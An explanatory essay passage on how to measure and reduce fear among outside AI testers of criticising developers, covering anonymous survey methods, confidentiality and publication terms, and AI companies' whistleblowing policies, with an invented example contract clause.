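Participants have to believe that the developer will never see their individual answers. In *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*, students said they had not felt obliged to join a study of their own course, partly because the course director had no role in asking them. One thought a request from the director might have made them "a little more inclined" to agree. In a testing programme, the course director's equivalent is whoever chooses the testers for the next model.

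Developers have their own reasons not to survey workers about whether they are afraid to criticise the company. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that monitoring red teamers' wellbeing can get mixed up with workplace surveillance, and that very bad findings increase an employer's legal liability. A survey about fear would raise the same problems.

A university or an independent research firm is a better choice to run the survey, provided it keeps the raw answers to itself and gives the developer only totals. People sometimes admit to an outsider that they felt pressured. In *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, 29% of people who had taken part in earlier research in western Ethiopia said they had felt pressured to consent, and another 15% reported undue influence.

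The developer still has to cooperate, because only it has a full list of participants. It also has to give them written permission to answer, since an NDA as broad as the one for OpenAI's biological bounty could forbid them from answering. The permission should include a promise never to demand the raw data. But OpenAI has subpoenaed its non-profit critics, so a researcher would do better to destroy the link between names and answers than to rely on a promise.

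AIWI's survey of employees at large AI developers shows how hard it is to reassure respondents that they will stay anonymous. Every question is optional, including which company they work for. AIWI doesn't record IP addresses, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. Since anybody could fill in an anonymous form, the survey includes trivia that only insiders would know. AIWI also monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch fakes, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. There may be an innocent explanation, but a nervous employee who noticed both statements might well decide not to take the survey.

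AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so a sceptical developer would probably dismiss a high figure it reported for fear of criticism. Developers can also be hostile to surveys they haven't agreed to. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

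### Existing scales

Psychologists have measured similar feelings for decades, mostly in hospitals and offices. The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale measures how far psychiatric patients felt that going into hospital was somebody else's decision. It has five true-or-false statements about freedom, choice, initiative, control and influence. They are part of a longer questionnaire, the Admission Experience Survey, which also covers threats, force and whether patients could voice an opinion.

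In *Perceived coercion in psychiatric hospital admission*, Golay, Semlali and colleagues (2017) tested a French version on 152 patients in Lausanne. Patients admitted against their will scored much higher on perceived coercion than voluntary patients, by 1.26 standard deviations. The 43 patients who answered again within two weeks gave fairly similar answers.

The scale also detects pressure on people who formally had a choice. Aluh, Azeredo-Lopes and colleagues (2024) surveyed 208 patients in Portugal for *Revisiting the psychometric properties of the McArthur admission experience survey*. Involuntary patients averaged 3.3 out of 5, but voluntary patients averaged 2.1. Most AI testers also formally have a choice, but may still have felt unable to refuse a particular clause. The Portuguese patients' answers about having had a say changed considerably in about 12 days, so it would be wise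 to ask testers about the signing soon afterwards.

Measures of employee silence ask people what they keep to themselves and why. Nine of the 76 studies in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* used a scale by Van Dyne and colleagues that separates resignation, fear, and a wish to protect the organisation as reasons for silence. In *Exploring the Impact of Authentic Leadership on Nurses' Organisational Citizenship Behaviour*, the items about fear had a reliability of 0.77. Reliability measures how consistently people answer related items. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Reliability doesn't show that people with high scores withhold more, which is hard to check because nobody sees what they withheld.

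Amy Edmondson's 1999 psychological safety scale has seven statements about whether team members can take risks such as admitting a mistake. Its reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across nine datasets in *Relationships between changing communication networks and changing perceptions of psychological safety*. People tend to misread the statement that nobody on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. Dropping it raised the scale's reliability from 0.65 to 0.76 in *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*.

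The table gives one item from each scale, with an invented version for AI testers.

| Scale | Original item | Version for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| **MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale** | "I chose to come into the hospital" | "I felt free to refuse the confidentiality terms" |
| **Van Dyne silence scale** | "I do not speak up and suggest ideas for change, based on fear" | "I left a fault out of my report because I feared losing future work" |
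| **Edmondson psychological safety scale** | "If I make a mistake in this team, it is held against me" | "If I criticise the developer in public, it will be held against me" |

### Adapting the scales to AI testers

The largest change to Edmondson's items is to name the developer. The items concern a team. Many red teamers work alone, and those who have a team may trust their colleagues but fear the client. *The Survey Measure of Psychological Safety and Its Association with Mental Health*, which tested a related scale on 400 Japanese workers, found that answers about the team's leader grouped separately from answers about colleagues. A rater would need three sets of questions, about her colleagues, her vendor and the developer.

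The questions also have to cover public criticism, since the silence and safety scales mostly concern speaking up inside an organisation. They should cover the testing and the publication as well as the signing. Critics of the MacArthur questionnaire have similarly complained that it deals only with admission to hospital.

Some items won't make sense for everyone. *Perceived coercion amongst healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* adapted the MacArthur items for hospital staff, but dropped two about choosing to work with Covid patients because most staff had never had a choice. A rater whose vendor assigned her to a project had no choice either. The paper also asked separately about pressure from managers, colleagues and the public, and about pressure that people put on themselves.

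That last distinction matters because not all pressure comes from the company. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, many people felt some pressure to join a genetic study they knew was voluntary, and half felt a social duty to join. A tester might soften a report out of loyalty to an engineer she likes. If the survey records only "pressure", readers can't distinguish her from a tester who was threatened.

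Nobody appears to have published results from using any of these scales with people who test AI models. Researchers have applied Edmondson's work to other questions about AI. *Safety First* (2026), for example, studied employees who adopt AI tools, and *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied teams with undisclosed AI members.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asked workers who reviewed red-team conversations how much the task had made them feel each of ten things, including "afraid", "ashamed" and "inspired". The questions covered the material's effect on the workers, not whether they feared criticising Anthropic. Anthropic sent the survey through a shared Slack channel, and responses were sporadic.

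Researchers would need to validate an adapted scale separately. They could check whether testers who depend on the developer for most of their income score higher than professors who test for a few hours a year, much as Golay and colleagues compared involuntary with voluntary patients. If both groups scored the same, either dependence matters less than most people think or the scale doesn't work.

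### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit something without revealing who admitted it. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) used one to estimate how many people had thought about leaving their partner. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw three harmless statements, and the other half saw the same three plus the sensitive one. Everyone reported how many statements were true for them, but not which ones.

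Suppose a researcher asks 100 testers how many of three harmless statements, such as "I tested the model in more than one language", are true of them. Another 100 testers get the same three statements plus "I left out or softened a criticism because I feared the consequences". The first group reports an average of 1.8 true statements and the second 2.1. Since only the extra statement differs, the gap of 0.3 means that an estimated 30% of testers left out or softened a criticism out of fear.

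The estimate is very imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is √(0.9²/100 + 0.9²/100), or about 0.127. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 5% to 55%, so at least some testers probably held back.

The method doesn't work in a programme of 30 people, because with 15 in each group the margin of error is plus or minus 64 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 1,250 people, and only a large rating vendor is likely to have that many.

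An ordinary anonymous question to 200 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points at the same rate, so the list experiment is worth using only if many people would lie when asked directly. Researchers can also combine the two methods by counting the people who openly admit the behaviour and using the list only to estimate how common it is among the rest. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes this approach.

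Privacy also fails when someone reports that all four statements are true, because that count reveals the sensitive one, as *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out. The usual remedy is to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The paper also describes a more efficient design in which both groups answer the sensitive question. One group adds a "yes" to its count and the other subtracts it, so the gap between the averages is twice the share of people who said yes. With the same spread of answers, the margin for 200 testers would fall from 25 points to about 12.

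This method assumes that people count honestly once they feel protected. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that the estimate is biased if they don't, and proposes a way to estimate how often people misreport. A frightened tester may well leave the sensitive statement out of her count, since she can tell from it what the survey is about.

### Randomised response

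Randomised response uses chance to protect the people surveyed. Each tester privately rolls a die before answering "Have you held back a criticism because you feared the consequences?" If she rolls a one she says yes, and if she rolls a six she says no, whatever the truth. On any other number she answers honestly. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether she was answering honestly or following the die.

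Suppose 40% of 100 testers say yes. One-sixth of the testers, or 16.7%, said yes because of the die, which leaves 23.3% who said yes honestly. Only two-thirds of the testers were answering honestly, so the estimate is 23.3 divided by 66.7, or 35%. The margin of error is about 14 points, compared with nine for a direct question to the same number of people. With 30 testers it would be about 26 points, which is narrower than the list experiment's but still too wide to be very useful.

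The protection is only partial. On these figures, about 73% of the people who said yes really had held back, so a company that saw individual answers could strongly suspect each of them, though it couldn't prove anything. Raising the share of forced answers would protect people better but widen the margin of error further.

People may also refuse to follow the die. A tester who has never held anything back might be reluctant to say yes just because she rolled a one. If six of the roughly 17 people who rolled a one said no instead, the estimate would fall from 35% to 26%. Letting people use their own die helps, because they may suspect that a website records the roll.

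### Programmes too small for these methods

Many expert programmes have only a few dozen members. If all 30 testers in a programme answer an anonymous direct question, the result has no sampling error. Some testers may still not answer honestly, and the outside researcher can try to reduce that risk in two ways.

The simplest method is to have each tester answer the same questions about the model twice, once in a signed report to the developer and once anonymously to the researcher. Suppose six of 30 signed reports describe the safeguards as inadequate, but 15 of the anonymous ones do. At least nine people were harsher in private. This comparison measures the difference in what people said, so it doesn't depend on their admitting to fear. It doesn't prove that they were afraid, since people may be careless or exaggerate when they are anonymous. Asking for evidence in both versions would reduce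 that problem.

Interviews can explain the gap. An outside interviewer should ask about particular decisions, such as the last thing a tester cut from a report and what she expected to happen if she left it in, because "Are you afraid of the company?" is likely to get a polite no. The interviewer also has to allow for reasons other than fear. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers interviewed could readily identify ethical problems, but many lacked the authority, incentives or organisational support to act on them.

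Interviewers can also reach people whom no developer would put on a list. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Equidem reports that NDAs silence these workers and that some are punished for speaking out. The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show what share of such workers it affects.

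A small number of interviews can miss a fairly common problem, even if the interviewees are chosen at random. If a company had threatened one in five members of a large programme, 12 interviews would include none of them about 7% of the time.

Results from small groups can expose individuals, so researchers don't report on groups below a minimum size, commonly five or ten. In a programme of 30, a minimum of ten allows at most three groups, so the researcher might compare biologists with everyone else but not break the biologists down by country.

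A minimum group size isn't enough to keep answers anonymous. If a report gives results for all 12 testers and separately for the 11 who are biologists, anyone can subtract to get the answer of the twelfth, a lawyer. Readers can also compare surveys. If four of ten testers report fear in March and five of 11 do in June, after one person has joined, readers will guess that the newcomer is the fifth. And if all ten members of a group say yes, the total reveals everybody's answer, so a cautious researcher would report the result as "most". Written comments need paraphrasing, because colleagues recognise each other's style.

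### Errors that make fear look rarer than it is

The people most afraid to criticise a developer are the least likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 20 of 50 testers have held back criticism. If only five of those 20 return the survey, along with 25 of the other 30, then five of 30 respondents, or 17%, will report holding back, when the true figure is 40%. Making the survey anonymous helps only if people believe their answers can't be traced to them.

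The researcher can at least show how much the missing answers could matter. The true figure would be 10% if none of the 20 people who didn't reply had held back, and 50% if all of them had. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing 17% alone, and it gives the developer a reason to help raise the response rate.

Critics may also have left before the survey begins. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming for generative AI, describes a team that tested for pornographic content. Men who expressed discomfort left or were reassigned, and women gradually took over the work because managers considered them more "stable" and less likely to quit. A survey of the remaining team would have missed the people who objected, and might have made the work seem more bearable than it was. Researchers should therefore invite everyone who ever joined, including people who quit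 or whom the company didn't invite back. People who refused to sign the terms should get a separate survey, since they may know best why others signed.

Low reported fear can also mean that nobody had anything to criticise. Suppose five of 40 testers noticed a serious fault, and four of those five say they kept quiet about it. The four are 10% of all the testers but 80% of those who had a serious fault to report. A questionnaire in *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* deals with this by asking first whether people noticed a problem, then whether they spoke to someone who could change it. Those who stayed silent choose among reasons such as "fear of negative consequences" and "nothing would have changed anyway".

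If very few testers noticed anything to criticise, the survey can't measure how often testers withhold criticism, and a low figure doesn't show that they feel free to speak. To test this better, a developer could leave a known, harmless fault in the version it gives to every tester and tell only the outside researcher. Everyone who found the fault would then have the same thing to criticise, and the researcher could count how many mentioned it in private but left it out of their signed reports.

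## Writing terms and reporting channels that leave room for criticism

An anonymous survey can show a developer that its testers are withholding criticism. To change that, the developer has to rewrite the testers' agreements and give them a safe way to raise concerns. One contract that OpenAI has excerpted calls the evaluator a "Supplier", which suggests that some testing agreements are adapted from ordinary purchasing contracts. Whoever runs a testing programme may therefore have to argue for each change with the company's lawyers.

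### Choices for the agreement

The change with the widest effect is to list what is secret instead of covering everything non-public. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI engineer William Saunders separates trade secrets, which could help another company replicate a system, from other non-public information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The list should cover trade secrets and only a few named items of the other kind. Lawyers will object that nobody can foresee everything a tester might see, so the company can keep the right to add items by marking them as secret when it hands them over, provided it can't mark the tester's own observations.

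The list can also be shorter for people with less access. A volunteer who can only chat with a model needs to keep far fewer secrets than an evaluator who can retrain it. Hurel and colleagues rate questioning a model and seeing evaluation results as the least risky kinds of access overall, and permission to alter a model's internals as the most risky.

An end date stops confidentiality duties from lasting longer than they are needed. One of OpenAI's published excerpts ends most duties two years after the disclosure, but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time to restrict discussion of a chatbot that may have been replaced by then. Developers can fairly argue that some secrets deserve longer protection, so it makes sense to set separate limits. Any limit tied to a product's launch needs a fallback, such as a year after the test, in case the product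 never goes on sale.

The end date should refer to the product, not the exact version tested. Another OpenAI excerpt treats unreleased "versions and snapshots" as non-public, so a fault found in an early snapshot could stay secret after launch. The tester should state which version she used so readers don't assume the fault is still there.

An agreement that lets a company review a text before publication needs to state the grounds for review and set a deadline. OpenAI reviews evaluators' texts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. This can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute a judgement such as "the testing was rushed". The agreement could let the company comment on anything but require the removal only of listed secrets. Fifteen business days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice normally allows, should be enough for a short report. If the company worries that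 one missed email could release a secret, the agreement can require a reminder before silence counts as approval.

The agreement can also set out a minimum of content that the company cannot cut. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that every evaluator disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Readers need this information to interpret the rest, so the company's review should not cover it, except where details of the method are dangerous.

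Testers who are unsure of their rights may assume the worst, so it helps if the terms state plainly that they may publish opinions and negative findings. A developer that fears someone will present a hunch as a test result can ask testers to separate measurements from opinions and to report how many times they tried something. It can also publish a reply. Favourable texts should go through the same review as critical ones, because otherwise praise will be published sooner.

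Non-disparagement clauses are best left out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that its employment, separation and settlement agreements contain none, apart from some mutual ones. A ban on harassment protects staff from personal attacks without banning criticism of the product. If both sides insist on a mutual promise, it can expire after a year and exempt anything about safety. Individuals can face large penalties for breaking these agreements. The same index reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams faces $50,000 for each breach of hers with Meta.

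A developer can borrow terms for contacting regulators from OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which lets people report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. A tester's agreement should also name authorities in the tester's own country, since the American ones on OpenAI's list are of little use to someone in Nairobi. If the developer doubts that a small agency can protect a working jailbreak, it can ask people to describe the danger first and send the method through a secure channel, as long as it makes clear that this is a request and not a condition.

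Participants should also be free to show others the agreement. Readers need to know the terms to judge a report, and a redaction statement is more informative if they know what the company was allowed to redact. Developers have an interest in hiding negotiated fees and security procedures, but they can keep those parts private and publish the standard form. OpenAI has published excerpts from a contract that makes its own terms confidential, so it evidently does not think disclosing such terms does much harm.

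The hardest promise to write is that criticism won't affect future access. Losing access is the penalty that outside testers have most reason to expect, but a developer must be able to choose its testers, and it will worry that everyone it doesn't invite back will allege retaliation. A bare promise is also difficult to enforce because motives are hard to prove. A better term would require the company to write its selection criteria before it reads any reports, and to have someone outside the product team apply them. For an evaluation organisation, the company could commit to a fixed number of rounds and reserve the right to end them early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. The evaluator would then know that it could not lose the next round because of one harsh report.

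### Dangerous findings

Some findings need separate treatment because they remain unsafe to publish even after a launch or a deadline. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts should require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, and should protect good-faith research from liability.

ISED recommends tailoring disclosure to the audience. An evaluator could give the developer the full jailbreak, share it securely with a government AI institute, and leave it out of any public report. The public report can still explain how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

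If one repair will fix a flaw, delaying publication is enough. Otherwise it is better to publish the result without the method. In both cases the evaluator should be free to disclose that something has been withheld, and why.

The company should not have the final say on which findings are too dangerous to publish, because evidence of a weak safeguard is embarrassing as well as hazardous. Before the work starts, the agreement could name an outside judge who understands the hazard and whom both sides accept. The judge would decide only whether a passage would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm. The tester could publish the rest of the report in the meantime. A lone tester can't be expected to share the cost, so the company could pay the judge a fixed fee but have no power to replace them.

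A developer may reply that an outsider could misjudge whether a method is safe to publish, and that nobody can take back a published method. That is a good reason to let the outsider withhold a method in doubtful cases, but not to let the company withhold the result.

Government institutes have the security and expertise for this role, but they may prefer secrecy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings from US and British government testing stay internal because the evaluators prefer it. The OpenAI Foundation committee that hears Transluce's disagreements with OpenAI is too close to the company to count as an outside judge.

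### The "Right to Warn" letter

Good terms help people who want to publish. Others would rather raise a concern privately first, and need to know that it will reach someone who can act on it. The best-known demands on this subject come from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), the open letter of 4 June 2024. Six of its 13 signatories stayed anonymous, four of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. It asks developers to commit to four principles:

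1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with money people have already earned.
2. They will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as these bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
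4. They will not retaliate against current and former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle requires the most of companies, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not define "adequate" or say who decides whether a process has failed, and a company and its critic would probably disagree about both.

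The first principle covers "any agreement", so it would extend to a tester's contract. The other three mention only current and former employees, so a developer could adopt the whole letter and still give a volunteer red teamer no reporting channel.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to AIWI, OpenAI's spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous Integrity Line, open since April 2024, and a new safety committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to drop their non-disparagement clauses, so not all the progress on the first principle was due to the letter.

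OpenAI has gone less far on the others. Its current policy protects reports to authorities but lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union mentions that going public may sometimes be protected, as EU law requires. Yet in the survey for the AI Safety Index, OpenAI chose "broadly protected" for a question about external disclosures to regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, adding a note that mentions only government agencies. Testers should rely on the policy rather than the survey answer.

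### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI has published the fullest whistleblowing policy of any leading developer. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because Anthropic's broader whistleblowing policy remains internal. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that describe some of their rules.

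The table compares the four. The policy score and the governance grade come from the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Outside participants covered | Who receives reports | Policy score (out of 10) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Contractors, apparently; unpaid testers unclear | Several channels, one run by an outside provider | 5.7 | B |
| **Google** | Its "extended workforce"; unpaid testers unclear | Several internal channels | 5.6 | C− |
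| **OpenAI** | Anyone "providing services" to the company | Managers, HR, legal staff, the compliance team or the Integrity Line | 5.4 | C |
| **Meta** | Contractors, apparently; unpaid testers unclear | For AI risks, senior AI managers, under a protocol still in development | 4.7 | D+ |

All four companies ban retaliation. The other five companies in the index scored 1.0 or less for their policies. Alibaba Cloud received a D− for governance, and xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F.

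OpenAI's wording is the most helpful to outsiders. It should cover a red teamer on a project, and probably an unpaid council member too, since giving advice is a service. But someone whose project ended last month no longer provides services, and outside the EU the policy doesn't mention former workers. The company could close this gap by adding "or who has provided". OpenAI also asks extended workers to take concerns about misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter is urgent or involves OpenAI staff. A rater with a complaint about her vendor would therefore normally have to take it to that vendor first.

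People who report misconduct to OpenAI can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation. The process is reasonable for technical disagreements, but it may disappoint someone who thinks the right people have made a reckless decision.

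AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version of OpenAI's policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still has no appeals process, and its ban on retaliation may not be legally enforceable where no statute backs it. AIWI discussed its recommendations with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy.

Under Meta's planned protocol, all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. This is a weakness because a tester who thought one of them was ignoring a danger would be reporting to that same person.

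Outsiders can also report faults to Anthropic through a disclosure form, bug bounties and an email address for jailbreaks and safety issues, all listed in its *Voluntary Commitments*. These are useful for reporting that a model misbehaves, but less suitable for a complaint that a manager pressed a tester to soften her findings. A testing programme needs a contact for such complaints who has no part in choosing the next round of testers. Anonymity won't always protect the tester, because if only six people have tested a model, the company can often guess who wrote a report.

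### How the index sets its grades

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The index averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages those area grades to produce an overall grade. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+.

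Anthropic's B is for governance as a whole, and whistleblowing has no separate letter grade. Three whistleblowing indicators count towards the governance grade: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The experts also consider the company's legal structure, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator.

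The policy scores in the table are more specific. The institute itself rated 29 features, such as protection for contractors and a deadline for replies, from 0 to 10, and gave 0 where it had no information. It drew most of the features from international standards and the EU Whistleblower Directive.

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy states that the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line. Full marks for that feature would raise OpenAI's score from 5.4 to 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. But OpenAI also scored 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, although AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer that people can report to a board member or committee.

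Google's score is harder to check because it rests on survey answers about a policy that Google doesn't publish. Google received 9 out of 10, up from 7 in the previous edition, for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. The index doesn't mention the lifelong ban on criticism in Google's older contracts, which Google says it doesn't enforce against former staff.

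One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a policy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether she graded OpenAI's governance. One grade among several would have a limited effect, but disclosing who graded each area would show whether hers was included. The evidence also predates OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees that autumn, so the next edition may be a better guide to how the company treats dissent.

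### Independent advice

AIWI recommends that anyone with a concern see an independent lawyer before telling the company, because the company's own lawyers act for the company. It cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, but most whistleblowers probably start by reporting internally, so the figure doesn't show that doing so is more dangerous. A more practical reason for legal advice is a US Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower awards, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company. Someone who suspects securities fraud may therefore lose that protection by waiting to see what the company does.

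AIWI runs a free service called Third Opinion for technical questions. A person submits a question anonymously, without confidential details, through an encrypted tool. AIWI and the person choose experts together, and AIWI passes on the experts' answers. *Launching Third Opinion* promises that the question will be shared only with people the sender has agreed to. The service deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

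AIWI gives the example of Tom, who notices that his company doesn't publish its model evaluations and isn't sure whether this matters. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The question reveals little because it doesn't name the company. A tester would find it harder to ask whether a particular failure rate is normal, since the rate may be confidential. She could instead ask what rate experts would consider alarming in that type of product and compare the answer with her own figures.

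If she is still worried, AIWI can put her in touch with organisations to which she can disclose confidential details under legal privilege. AIWI's *Contact Hub* acknowledges that most of these organisations have no AI specialists of their own, and offers to supply experts. One of the organisations, Whistleblower Aid, handles disputes over NDAs, and about half of its cases come from the technology industry. Some defence funds also provide free lawyers and grants towards legal costs. They choose their cases and set the amounts themselves, so a tester should have an answer from one before she does anything that could get her sued.

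These services mainly address people who work inside AI companies. An outside tester should ask at the start whether they would take her case.

### One clause rewritten

Suppose a maths teacher agrees to test Plover, an invented AI tutor that schools can't yet buy. The company sends her this clause, also invented, which combines restrictions found in OpenAI's published excerpts:

> The Tester shall keep confidential all non-public information obtained through the Programme, including the Model's outputs, the Tester's findings and the terms of this Agreement, and shall not publish anything about the Programme without the Company's written approval.

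A narrower version could read:

> 1. The Tester shall keep only the following secret:
>    (a) how the Company designs and trains the Model, while this remains a trade secret;
>    (b) unannounced dates, prices and features, until the Company announces them;
>    (c) outputs and test results, until the launch or 12 months after the test, whichever comes first;
>    (d) pupils' personal data, permanently;
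>    (e) methods of exploiting a security flaw, until the Company repairs it or the Reviewer permits publication.
> 2. The Tester shall send the Company any report of test results 15 business days before publishing it. The Company may require the removal only of items listed in paragraph 1. If the Company does not answer within that time, despite one reminder, the Tester may publish. The Reviewer, an outside expert named in this Agreement, shall settle disputes within 10 business days.
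> 3. Subject to paragraph 1, the Tester may publish opinions and findings, favourable or not, and the terms of this Agreement.
> 4. Nothing in this Agreement prevents the Tester from consulting a lawyer or reporting a concern to a regulator, the police or a legislator, with or without telling the Company.
> 5. The Company shall not end or refuse access because the Tester has used these rights. Before the test begins, the Company shall give the Tester its written criteria for choosing future testers.

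An agreement for a general-purpose model would also need an item on instructions that could help someone cause serious harm. Those instructions would stay secret until the Reviewer permitted publication.

During the test, Plover accepts 18 of 120 wrong answers as correct. An unusual request also makes it display another pupil's homework. Under the original clause, the teacher would need approval to publish anything in the table below.

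| What the teacher learned | When she may publish it under the new clause |
|---|---|
| The test lasted a week, under these terms | At once |
| Plover accepted 15% of wrong answers | At launch |
| Plover can show one pupil another's work | At launch, without the method |
| The request that triggers this | After the repair, or when the Reviewer permits it |
| The planned launch date | When the company announces it |
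| How the company trains Plover on teachers' corrections | When it is no longer a trade secret |
| The other pupil's homework | Never |

The company still controls its training method, its launch plans and the details of the security flaw, and it has until the launch to fix the marking. But it can't keep the 15% figure from schools deciding whether to buy Plover. If the company cancels Plover, the teacher can publish the figure a year after the test.

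The company's lawyers will probably resist paragraph 5 most. If they strike it out, the other four paragraphs still work, but the teacher should assume that the company might not invite her to test the next version after a critical report.
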